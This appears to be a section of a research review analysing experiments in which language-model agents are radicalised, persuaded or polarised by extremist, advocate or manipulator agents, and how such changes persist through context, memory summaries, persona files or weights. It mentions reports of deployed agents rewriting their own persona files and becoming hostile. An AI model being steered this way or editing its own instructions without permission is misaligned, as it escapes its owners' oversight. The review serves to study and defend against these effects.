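A model can role-play consistently without another agent influencing it. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 controversial statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". They statistically analysed the answers to group the statements into nine clusters. One contained partisan political issues, for example, and another contained beliefs about ghosts and the supernatural. The researchers then had models play the respondents and predict their answers.

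Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Seckin and colleagues used, was off by an average of 1.91 points when it predicted a person's opinions from demographic information alone. When the prompt also gave the person's opinion on one statement from the same cluster, the error fell to 1.60. An opinion on a statement from a different cluster increased it to 2.16. ChatGPT, GPT-4o mini and Mistral also did better with a related opinion and gained little or nothing from an unrelated one. One line in the prompt therefore made a character's opinions on related subjects more realistic, without any attempt at persuasion.

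Prediction error doesn't directly measure how much a model's answers moved. The unrelated opinions made Llama's predictions worse, so they must have changed some of its answers. Still, the results show that a model can extend one opinion to related subjects as part of playing a character. After 30 turns, a target's context contains many messages about the importance of satisfying work, most of them probably enthusiastic. A model that continues the character consistently would likely give "Meaningful work is essential" a high score.

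### What a stronger test would need

The comparison belief should initially matter as much to the target as the one the influencer amplifies. For example, a target radicalised about its job could answer questions about its religion. If its commitment to religion also rose, the influencer might have made the character more zealous in general rather than strengthened one system of beliefs. Asking about a trivial preference, such as a liking for violets, can't reveal this, because even a zealous character may not care about it.

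The related beliefs should come from independent data, such as Chuang and colleagues' clusters, rather than from the target itself. They should also vary in how closely they relate to the topic discussed. After a conversation about banning cars, the questionnaire might ask about cycle lanes, fuel taxes, gun control and ghosts, in that order. Gun control is linked to the first two more by party politics than by logic. We would learn more from a gradual decline in the effect across these topics than from asking only about one near-restatement and one irrelevant preference.

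The researchers could measure the contribution of role-play by adding a sentence to the persona saying that the belief is extremely important to the character, then giving the questionnaire without any conversation. If the answers matched those given after a conversation, the spillover would show only that the model was answering as a character who cares strongly about the belief.

Testing for sycophancy requires a different comparison, because the influencer's messages are still in the context when the target completes the questionnaire. The researchers could have someone who clearly rejects the belief ask the same questions, and see whether the target moderates its answers. This would not show whether the position lasts once the influencer's messages are gone.

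The test should also include behaviour that the questionnaire doesn't mention. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measured, among other things, how often a model stated a need or answered "I don't know", though the beliefs it studied were instilled through training. In two of its three belief domains, the instilled belief predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire. A radicalised target might similarly be asked to divide a fixed city budget among transport, schools and parks, without any reference to the earlier conversation. Giving more to one cause would leave less for the others, which isn't true of an offer of imaginary money.

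### Arguments without provocation

An influencer can also give the target reasons, which might change its answers without pressure or flattery. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested this on five models that were not given personas. The study used 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions, such as whether the Great Schism, the split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one side, for a total of 132 arguments. Each argument was a single sentence without rhetorical devices, for instance that the schism allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop.

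The models answered each question 50 times without the arguments and 50 times with them, and the most common type of answer counted as the model's response. The repetitions probably added little, because the models ran at a setting that always favours the most probable continuation. The table shows how many of the 30 responses supported the arguments' side when the arguments appeared in a single paragraph.

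| Model | "YES" without arguments | "YES" with arguments | "I agree" without arguments | "I agree" with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 13 | 0 | 3 |

Support increased in every row, but by very different amounts, and most responses that did not already support the arguments' position did not change to support it. When Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the radicalisation experiment, had to choose between "I agree" and "I disagree", it still answered "I disagree" to 25 of the 30 questions after reading the arguments. The wording of the question mattered as much as the model. When the prompt stated the viewpoint, added "Right?" and asked for YES or NO, almost all the responses were neutral, and none changed to support the viewpoint after the arguments.

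In another version, the prompt presented the arguments one at a time and falsely showed the model as having already agreed with each. Compared with the single paragraph, this raised the number of agreements on "I agree" or "I disagree" questions from 12 to 17 for gpt-oss, from 5 to 9 for Llama 3.1 and from 3 to 12 for Gemma. It had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 and reduced Mistral's agreements from 17 to 5. A record of earlier agreement can therefore make a model more likely to agree, even if the record is false. Something similar might happen in a long conversation with a friendly influencer, where the target agrees with one modest statement after another.

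To see whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions. Llama 3.3 had answered "YES" to 13 questions when given the relevant arguments in a single paragraph. With unrelated arguments, it did so for only 2, about the same as with no arguments. This shows that a list of confident sentences is not enough to produce the effect. Cisneros-Velarde also takes it as evidence against sycophancy, but a sycophantic model would likewise respond only to the relevant arguments, because only those strongly suggest what the user thinks about the question. The harmless preferences in the spillover test have the same weakness as a control.

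The two experiments measure different things, since a choice between YES and NO shows which side a model takes but not how intensely. Even so, plain arguments may account for some of the effect that Seckin and colleagues attribute to radicalisation, because their control influencer neither supports nor challenges the belief and so gives the target no reasons to care more about it. Adding a control influencer that offers the same reasons but isn't instructed to push would show how much the pushing adds.

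## A few extremists in a group of agents

In Seckin and colleagues' study, the influencer has its target's full attention for 30 turns. On a network, an extremist agent has to compete with other agents' posts, but its readers can also pass its message on. Chen and colleagues tested how far a few extremists can shift a whole group. Their framework, EXAM (Extremist Agent Modeling), places up to ten extremists, usually five, in a population of 104 agents.

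### How the EXAM simulations work

The program arranges the agents in a ring, links each one to its six nearest neighbours, and redirects about a fifth of the 312 links at random. Ordinary agents play personas with an age, a job, an income and scores for traits such as empathy and altruism. The extremists' prompt fixes their answers and tells them to be "loud, emotionally intense" and to recruit others. In the election scenario, for example, they campaign for an outsider candidate, spread claims of fraud and reject electoral reform as a trap. Because the extremists are emotional, immovable and trying to radicalise others all at once, the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

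In each round, the ordinary agents rate six items from 1 to 7, such as how willing they are to vote or to share an unverified claim of fraud. Their memory is a diary of reflections on their earlier ratings. They also read a description of their social environment and whatever part of the extremist narrative has reached them. A run ends when the ratings change by less than 0.15 points on average from one round to the next, or after five rounds. The published figures are averages of three runs.

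For each item *k*, the main measure is the drift towards the extremists' answer:

$$\Delta_k = \sigma_k\left(\bar{x}_k^{\text{final}} - \bar{x}_k^{\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average rating of all 104 agents, and σ is +1 if the extremists answer 7 and −1 if they answer 1. With GPT-5.5, willingness to vote rose from 3.423 to 6.394, a drift of +2.971. Support for electoral reform fell from 4.827 to 2.596. The extremists answer 1 on this question, so the drift is also positive (+2.231).

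### Drift in the election scenario

The table gives the average drift over all six items with five extremists.

| Model | All agents, after round 1 | All agents, final | Ordinary agents only, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.854 | +2.782 | +2.716 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.841 | +2.894 | +2.834 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +2.885 | +2.861 | +2.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.534 | +0.899 | +0.738 |

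The last two columns differ because the extremists' own ratings count towards the average. On willingness to vote, replacing five average agents with five who answer 7 adds 5 × (7 − 3.423) / 104, or about 0.17 points, even if nobody else changes. Over the six items, this contribution averages 0.197. An appendix to the paper removes it, which for GPT-5.5 gives

$$\Delta_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{2.782 - 0.197}{99/104} \approx 2.716$$

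Most of the drift therefore comes from ordinary agents. The extremists' own ratings account for about 7% of it with the first three models and 22% with Claude.

The four models looked about equally susceptible after the first round, when Claude's agents had moved almost as far as the others. Claude's final figure is low because its agents then largely moved back, mostly in the second round, while the extremists were still active. The runs with the other three models met the stopping rule after two rounds, so we don't know whether those agents would have moved back later.

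Chen and colleagues also report that more than 77% of ratings finished near one end of the scale (1–2 or 6–7) with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, compared with 41.8% with Claude. They don't give the starting percentages, which matter because some ratings were already near an end before anyone interacted. Willingness to share the fraud claim, for instance, started at an average of 1.846.

### Whether the extremists caused the drift

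The study measures drift from the agents' answers to a survey they took before interacting. In the results for a financial crisis, the row for 0% extremists contains these survey answers. None of the opinion scenarios, in the main text or the appendices, includes a run in which the agents interact without extremists.

Other things could have moved the ratings between the survey and the end of a run. The agents answered the same questions repeatedly and wrote about their previous answers, so their ratings could have shifted simply because they reconsidered them, or drifted towards agreement. If the survey left out the description of the social environment, adding it later could also have changed the ratings, since reading about mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses might make agents want to withdraw their savings without an extremist telling them to. Comparing the models is also difficult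 because the paper gives a single set of starting averages for all four in the election scenario. Each model's drift therefore includes any difference between those averages and the answers that model would have given at the start.

The number of extremists made almost no difference in the financial scenario, which Chen and colleagues ran with DeepSeek. The average drift was +2.796 with one extremist, +2.830 with five and +2.825 with ten. Among ordinary agents alone, it was +2.790, +2.800 and +2.761. This could mean that something other than the extremists caused the drift, but saturation could also explain it. The ratings were close to their limit, as the average could have risen by at most 3.423 points. EXAM also spreads the narrative, by default, using a model from epidemiology in which every agent that receives it can pass it on to its neighbours, whether or not the agent agrees. One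 extremist can therefore reach most of the network, and adding nine more makes little difference.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of influence. In a scenario about a local epidemic, the extremists opposed masks, and willingness to wear one fell from 5.875 to 2.558 with the default settings. Talking about an outbreak would, alone, more plausibly have raised it. In the election scenario, agents became more hostile to the political establishment but less willing to support electoral reform, an unusual combination that matches the extremists' profile. A general tendency to give higher ratings would have increased both.

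The published results for the financial crisis can't be used for this check, because the extremists answer 7 on all four items that Chen and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues also measured trust in financial institutions, on which the extremists answer 1, but left it out of the main results as uninformative. A fall in trust would rule out a general rise in ratings, though the crisis description could still have had an effect.

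Moving the extremists within the network also tests whether exposure matters, because the topic and the ordinary personas stay the same. When agents could "recover" and stop spreading the narrative, the drift in the epidemic scenario was +3.662 with extremists at the best-connected points and +3.152 with extremists at random points. Under the default model, where no agent recovers, it was +3.146 and +3.157, respectively. The first pair of figures suggests that exposure matters, but the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs.

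The extremist narrative therefore probably caused a good part of the drift in the election and epidemic scenarios, but the financial result is much less certain. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to run each scenario without extremists, keeping the number of rounds, the descriptions and the diaries the same.

### Defection in the prisoner's dilemma

EXAM's repeated prisoner's dilemma does have such a run. Each agent plays the same neighbours once per round for five rounds. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. The agents exchange no messages, but they know which agent they are playing and remember how it has behaved.

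Adding five permanent defectors reduced the cooperation rate from 0.954 to 0.830 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 with GLM-4.7, another large model. These rates include the extremists' own choices. If the extremists have an average number of neighbours, they make 5/104 of all choices and never cooperate, so the rate among ordinary agents is

$$r_{\text{ordinary}} = r_{\text{all}} \times \frac{104}{99}$$

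This gives about 0.872 for GPT-5.5 and 0.687 for GLM-4.7. The extremists' own defection accounts for more than a third of GPT-5.5's reported drop of 12.4 points and almost a third of GLM-4.7's drop of 12.5.

Ordinary agents might also defect only against the extremists, which would be sensible self-defence. Extremists make up about 5% of an ordinary agent's opponents. The last row of the table shows the cooperation rate we would expect if ordinary agents never cooperated with an extremist but treated one another as before.

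| Cooperation rate | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No extremists | 95.4% | 77.9% |
| Five extremists, all agents | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| Five extremists, ordinary agents only (estimate) | 87.2% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary agents, if they refused to cooperate only with extremists (estimate) | 90.8% | 74.1% |

Cooperation among ordinary agents fell about 4 points below this level with GPT-5.5 and 5 points below it with GLM-4.7, so some of the distrust apparently spread to games without extremists. These differences are small and based on three runs, but the DeepSeek results also suggest that distrust spread. The average payoff with extremists was 1.538 per choice, more than 30% lower than without them. Extremists take part in only about 30 of the 312 games in a round. Even if all of these had ended in mutual defection, the average would have fallen by only about 5% or 6%, so games between ordinary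 agents must have changed considerably.

The agents' notes suggest how this could happen. After each round, an ordinary agent rewrites its memory in no more than two sentences, focusing on whether cooperation or defection feels safer. After one opponent betrayed it, one agent concluded that cooperation "feels unsafe" and that it would defect to protect itself, without limiting this to that opponent. Asking for a separate note on each neighbour might reduce the spillover. Either way, the agents are reacting to losing points rather than adopting an extreme opinion.

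### Simulations with and without fixed agents

Two other studies ran their opinion simulations both with and without disruptive agents. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated Reddit discussions among 200 ordinary agents based on the histories of real users. It then added 80 advocate agents that always argued against the initial majority. After 50 rounds, a language model labelled the stance of the ordinary agents' posts.

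| Topic | Advocates' side | Ordinary agents on that side without advocates | With 80 advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The effect ranges from about 66 agents on capitalism to a single agent on feminism. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. The run without advocates doesn't support this, since 89.4% of agents ended in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. The model's own leanings on each topic could also explain the difference, but the study didn't test them.

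The Brexit discussion shows that agents' initial opinions can be a misleading baseline. Most ordinary agents initially opposed Brexit, but after 50 rounds without any advocates, only 11% still did, and 81% wrote posts that expressed no clear stance. With advocates in favour of Brexit, opposition fell to 1%. If He and colleagues had compared this with the agents' initial opinions, as Chen and colleagues do, they would have attributed the whole drop to the advocates, although most of it also occurred without them.

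Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, also compared each network with and without manipulators, over ten runs. The comparison is needed because, as they note, earlier simulations had already reproduced polarisation among language-model agents. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agents, theirs each have a stored opinion score from −1 to 1. One agent at a time writes a post, and each neighbour's model receives the post, the neighbour's current opinion and a "stubbornness" score, then returns a new opinion score. They turned up to six agents into manipulators by moving them to the extreme of the side they already favoured and making them post more often. Like Seckin and colleagues' resonance condition, this strengthens existing views instead of reversing them.

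The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions, and extremity as their average distance from zero:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v (o_v - \bar{o})^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v |o_v|$$

Even a few manipulators increased both measures, and six had more effect than two. They were most effective when the researchers spread them across communities. The paper shows these results only as curves, and both measures include the manipulators themselves. In a hypothetical network of 100 agents, moving six of them from 0.4 to 1 raises extremity by 6 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.036 before they influence anyone. The paper doesn't report the ordinary agents separately, so we can't tell how far they moved.

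Manipulators that never changed their opinion had a much larger effect than those that could be influenced in return. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues emphasise persistence, but they also set the unchanging manipulators' posting rate to the maximum and raised the others' rate by less. More frequent posting may explain part of the difference.

### Defences against manipulators

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested two kinds of moderator and several changes to the whole network. Neutral moderators keep an opinion of 0, while contrarian moderators take the extreme position opposite their neighbours' prevailing view. The network-wide changes include showing agents neutral or randomly chosen older posts, adding links between strangers, and having recipients ignore half of the posts by agents with strong opinions. These measures reduced polarisation, but generally not to the level seen without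 manipulators.

Contrarian moderators generally worked better than neutral ones in highly polarised networks under attack by manipulators. Without manipulators, contrarian moderators could increase polarisation because they introduced extreme opinions. Moderators count towards the averages, so a neutral moderator's own opinion of 0 lowers the extremity score even if no other agent changes its opinion.

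Encouraging everyone to post more had a notable effect. An agent's chance of writing the next post is its activity score divided by the sum of all agents' scores. In an invented example, six manipulators have a score of 1 and 94 ordinary agents average 0.1. The manipulators would write 6 / (6 + 9.4), or about 39%, of the posts. If the ordinary agents' average rose to 0.3, the manipulators' share would fall to 6 / (6 + 28.2), or about 18%. Six agents in a population of 100 can therefore write much of what the population reads.

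### The number of extremists and the amount of exposure

The studies appear to disagree about how many extremists it takes to move a group. In EXAM, almost the full drift occurred with a single extremist, whereas He and colleagues detected no effect on the abortion discussion from 5 or 20 advocates among 200 ordinary agents. An effect appeared only with 40 advocates and increased with 80 and 160.

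The results probably differ because the agents' exposure differed. In EXAM, the ordinary agents pass the narrative on automatically. In the Reddit simulation, 20 advocates are a small part of the discussion, and even 80 had little effect when they posted only every eighth round. He and colleagues also tested a single advocate among 50 ordinary agents and varied how many of them could see its posts. The share of ordinary agents on its side was 10.4% when none could see the posts, 23.4% when half could and 42.9% when all could. One widely read agent may therefore have more influence than many agents whose posts are rarely seen. For a network operator, limiting how widely the post about cars spreads might be more useful than counting the agents that agree with it.

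*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured exposure message by message. In 4,400 simulations, one or two persuaders tried to influence between 16 and 41 other agents over ten rounds. The topics were 55 policy statements, and the models were older ones from OpenAI and Google. After each round, the researchers gave every ordinary agent a multiple-choice question with seven answers and calculated its position from the probabilities *p* that the model assigned to them:

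$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

The score ranges from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. A model that splits its probability evenly between the neutral fourth answer and the fifth scores about 0.58. The score can change even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. The paper concludes that dense connections weaken a single persuader's influence, but nearly all the agents in the densest network started out somewhat or strongly in agreement, so they had less room to move.

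All of the main simulations included a persuader. The paper compares the agents with the answer the model gives when it has no persona and has read no posts. This shows the model's default leaning, but not where these agents would have ended up after ten rounds of ordinary conversation. The agents' starting scores add to the uncertainty. With one persuader, the program assigned each agent a score from 0.1 to 0.9 according to how close it was to the persuader, but described every agent below 0.3 as neutral. If the researchers counted change from the assigned score, an agent at 0.1 could appear to rise by 0.4 just by giving the neutral answer, which is 0.5 on the seven-answer question.

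The researchers then estimated how much each additional message from a persuader was associated with a change in the next round:

$$\Delta b_{i,t} = \alpha + \sum_c \beta_c\, x_{i,t,c} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *x* is the number of messages that agent *i* received through channel *c*, either directly from a persuader or through another agent, and β is the associated change per message. With one persuader, β for direct messages was between −0.0007 and +0.0007, and its sign differed between models. Most agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader, but those that read more of its messages did not consistently move further. The first few messages may have had nearly the full effect, or something else may have moved the agents. EXAM's results with one and ten extremists are ambiguous in the same way.

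The evidence of influence is better when two persuaders argued for opposite sides. Every model moved in the expected directions, with each direct message from the supporter associated with a shift of +0.0025 to +0.0055 and each one from the opponent with a shift of −0.0037 to −0.0069. The paper estimates that each persuader's direct messages added up to between about a sixth and a third of the scale over ten rounds. Messages that ordinary agents relayed usually had much smaller associations, although with Gemini 2.5 Pro the opponent's relayed messages were about as influential as its direct ones. These are still correlations, and an agent's position in the network affects both what it reads and the opinion it starts with.

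With two persuaders, the average position on each topic also ended much closer to the model's default answer than with one. The persuaders may have cancelled each other out, so that the model's own leaning determined the average. But the agents' initial opinions could also explain the difference, because they were spread evenly around neutral in the runs with two persuaders, while no agent started out opposed in the runs with one.

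Few of these changes were visible in what the agents wrote. Only 0.18% of ordinary agents' messages explicitly reversed a position, and 12.4% softened one. The measure used by He and colleagues labels posts, so it could miss changes that a direct question would reveal.

| Study | Disruptive agents | Ordinary agents | Comparison | Change among ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, opinions | 1–10 | 94–103 | Survey before interaction | 0.7–3.6 points out of a possible 6 |
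| Chen and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 99 | Same game without extremists | Cooperation down about 8–9 points (estimate) |
| He and colleagues, main test | 80 | 200 | Same discussion without advocates | 0.5–33.2 percentage points towards the advocates' side |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | 2–6 | The rest of each network | Same network without manipulators | Not reported separately |
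| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, one persuader | 1 | 17–41 | Model's answer without context | 69–83% of agents moved at least 0.10 in sparser networks |

### Polarisation written into the personas

A simulated network can become polarised without any extremists, because of how researchers describe ordinary people. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. Each persona included the respondent's party, vote, ideology, main political concerns and interests. They described the persona as loving any group or politician the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and as hating any rated 10 or less.

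The personas were already too partisan before they interacted. When asked to rate both parties, they favored their own by 15 points more than the real respondents did. Removing the statements about love and hate reduced this gap to the survey's value. But the personas still attributed good qualities to their own party and bad ones to the other almost uniformly, until the researchers also removed the sentence naming each persona's party.

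Michailidis and colleagues then put 500 agents on a simulated version of Twitter, where they could share posts and follow one another. They measured segregation with the E-I index:

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

*EL* is the number of links between the parties and *IL* the number within them, so −1 means complete segregation. With the full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. As the researchers removed the statements about love and hate, then party, then past vote, the share of links between parties rose towards 21.5% (an index of about −0.57), the figure from a study of American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same information from only the public biographies, which other agents saw, had little effect. The platform, model and survey respondents were the same throughout, so a few sentences in each agent's private prompt produced most of the segregation.

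Agents would be expected to become less partisan when their prompts contain less about parties, but the change was large even though the reduced personas still included the character's ideology and political concerns. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records a person's position on an issue but often not how much they care about it, whereas a persona turns every answer into an instruction that the model reads before each action. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not weaken the effect of the political statements. The study doesn't identify a correct persona, since no version matched all the real-world figures, and those figures came from legislators and politically engaged users, not ordinary voters.

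This makes it even more important to compare the experiments with extremists against a run without them. If the same personas polarise by themselves, they will also polarise in the comparison run, and the researchers won't blame the extremists for it. The studies by He and colleagues and by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues include such a run, as does the prisoner's dilemma in EXAM, but EXAM's opinion scenarios and the persuasion cascades do not.

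A comparison run cannot show whether the extremists would have the same effect on agents with different personas. The profiles used by He and colleagues include a measure of how often the real user changed stance, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that stubborn agents move less. The researchers therefore partly specified how easily these agents change their minds. A persona's format can also matter. Michailidis and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues in which writing personas as prose rather than as a bullet list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points, far more than the 8 or 9 points that ordinary agents lost because of EXAM's extremists.

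The persona Chen and colleagues publish for an ordinary agent in the election scenario describes a 33-year-old woman with average empathy and a strong sense of duty to society, but includes no party, past vote or political opinion. If explicit political statements matter as much as Michailidis and colleagues suggest, the extremists' narrative may move such an agent easily because her persona contains nothing that conflicts with it. Chen and colleagues could check this by adding a party and a past vote to each persona, then running the election scenario once with five extremists and once with none.

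## Whether a changed position lasts

Most of the experiments so far measured the target's position while the provocative messages, or the target's own notes about them, were still in its context. Suppose the post about cars has moved a target from opposing a ban to supporting one. Whether the target still supports the ban next week depends on whether the post, or its notes about the post, remain in its context.

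### What can carry a change

By itself, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. When an agent with persona *p* answers question *q* in a fresh conversation, it draws its answer *y* from the probabilities

$$P_\theta(y \mid p, q)$$

This expression does not include the quarrel about cars. If the persona, the question and the parameters θ (also called weights) are the same as before the quarrel, the target is exactly as likely to support a ban as it was then. A return to the old answers in a fresh conversation is therefore no evidence that the target resisted, because the old answers would return whether it had resisted or not.

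A model's changed position can last only if something carries it into a later context or into the weights. What "lasting" means depends on what carries it over.

| Carrier | The change lasts if the target still gives the new answer... | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Running context | later in the same conversation | The conversation ends, or the program drops the old messages |
| Stored memory or summary | in a new conversation that loads the memory | Someone corrects the entry, or newer entries replace it |
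| Persona file | in every conversation that starts from the file | Someone restores the old file |
| Weights | in a fresh conversation with no memory and the original persona | The developer retrains the model or returns to an earlier version |

An agent on Moltbook can have the first three. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, the program whose agents Moltbook was built for. Each agent has a persona file, called SOUL.md, and a memory file. Its session continues from one visit to the next until it reaches the model's context limit, which was between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens in the study. The program then replaces the older part of the session with a summary, which can include a provocation without anyone deciding to keep it. An agent can also rewrite its persona file if its owner allows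 this. Wilson and colleagues cite reports of agents that became hostile this way, and blocked such edits in their experiment.

That experiment suggests that an edited persona file could have a large effect. Thirteen agents posted on Moltbook for a week. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words among agents that differed only in their persona files, and from 92 to 216 among agents that had the default persona but different models. An agent with a contrarian persona used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent. Each condition had only one agent, and the agent with the shortest messages was instructed to speak rarely, so the comparison partly reflects how extreme the files were. Both measures also capture style rather than positions. Still, the program loads the file at every session, so a line such as "You want cities to ban private cars"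 would outlast any single conversation.

### Four marks of depth

A changed answer can last without reflecting a deeper change, for instance if a memory file contains the note "say yes to the car ban". Four kinds of evidence would suggest a deeper change, though each has a weakness.

One sign that a model has adopted a position is that it keeps the position after the provocation stops. In *Persuasion Propagation*, agents stated a position on a disputed claim, read a persuasive or neutral text, and stated their position again. They stated it a third time after eight unrelated questions. For each model, the table compares the condition without a persuasion tactic with the tactic that produced the most lasting changes.

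| Model and condition | Changed and stayed changed | Changed and reverted | Never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, no tactic | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, appeal to authority | 69.4% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Mistral NeMo, no tactic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral NeMo, appeal to evidence | 45.9% | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tactic | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, appeal to evidence | 80.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

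GPT-4.1 nano's persistence rate was 69% with an appeal to authority and 52% without any tactic, so the appeal added only about 18 points. Llama's changes almost never faded, even though persuasion didn't cause most of them. A model may change its answer through instability and then repeat the new answer because it is in the conversation. The persuasive text also stayed in the context during the eight questions. A test of durable change would have to delete that text and the target's replies to it, and keep only the carrier under study.

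A new position also seems firmer if it survives counter-argument, for example if the target still supports a ban on cars after hearing good reasons to allow them. But resistance partly depends on how readily the model yields on any subject. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether two fine-tuned models (models given further training) kept correct answers under persuasion. GPT-4o mini did so in at least 93% of cases under every strategy, and Llama 3.3 70B in at most 46%. A single instruction can also produce complete resistance, as it did for the extremists in EXAM, so refusing every argument doesn't show that a position is deeply held.

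A deeper change should also affect the target's answers to related questions. If its new position is that cars should be banned, its answers should also reflect that cities would need more buses. But a model playing a supporter of the ban would answer the same way, which is also why the spillover in the radicalisation experiment could not rule out role-play.

The last mark is an effect on action, but an agent's behavior can change for reasons unrelated to its position. *Persuasion Propagation* also gave agents a web research task, such as finding ways to quit smoking, after trying to persuade them on a different topic. These agents took 56% longer than agents that had read a neutral text (96 seconds against 61). Agents that had read nothing took 83 seconds, so much of the gap came from the neutral text making agents faster. The persuasive text also increased web activity among agents that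 had not changed their position. A better test would use a decision that the position should affect, such as whether to approve a new car park.

### Change through a long context

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured a model's answers and actions before and after its context filled with debate or reading. In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the model a task with several possible actions, and another model judged which position the chosen action implied.

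| Model | Debate: changed answers | Debate: changed actions | Reading: changed answers | Reading: changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |

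After debates, Claude's actions changed more often than its answers, while the opposite was true of DeepSeek. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, most of the change in answers came early, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test might therefore miss much of the effect on behaviour.

The percentages count changes from the first answer, so they include any reconsideration instability. A second measure in the paper, based on agreement from 0 to 100, has a similar problem. It scores each change as

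$$d = s\,(y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}})$$

where *s* is +1 if the first answer was below 50 and −1 if it was above. Movement away from the model's original side therefore counts as positive. If a model first answered 90 and then chose a number at random, its second answer would average 50 and its score would average +40, although nobody had persuaded it. GPT-5's average after debates was +29.2. The reading results are better evidence of influence because answers generally moved towards the political side of the text.

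It is less clear what in the text changed the models' answers. For a smaller set of questions, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 changed about 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, even with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that general framing matters more than specific information. But Grok also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text seems to have been enough for this model.

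The researchers asked the questions immediately after the debate or reading, so the study shows what effect a full context can have, but not how long that effect lasts.

### Toxic influence through memory

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* examined what happens when a summary carries part of a hostile exchange forward. Its 200 pairs of toxic and neutral discussions ran on GPT-4o mini. In the main condition, each later agent read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion, which the program updated after every message:

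$$M_t = \mathrm{Summarize}(M_{t-1},\, x_{t-1})$$

Here *M* is the summary and *x* the latest message. The classifier Detoxify scored every text from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. No summary reached this threshold. In the toxic runs, summaries averaged 0.085, yet the messages that followed them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the neutral runs. For example, if a summary says that the discussion "has become heated", the next agent can infer that it is in a quarrel, even though the summary contains no insult. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* calls this memory laundering.

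The researchers varied what later agents could read to find out which channel carried the toxicity. The first column below gives the average increase in toxicity among later agents, and the second gives the increase in messages that followed a summary below the threshold.

| What later agents read | Increase in toxicity | Increase after a "clean" summary |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 0.268 | – |
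| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | – |
| Only the summary | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| That message and the summary | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| The same, after the program rewrote unsafe summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| The same, after the program removed toxic content from messages before summarising them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

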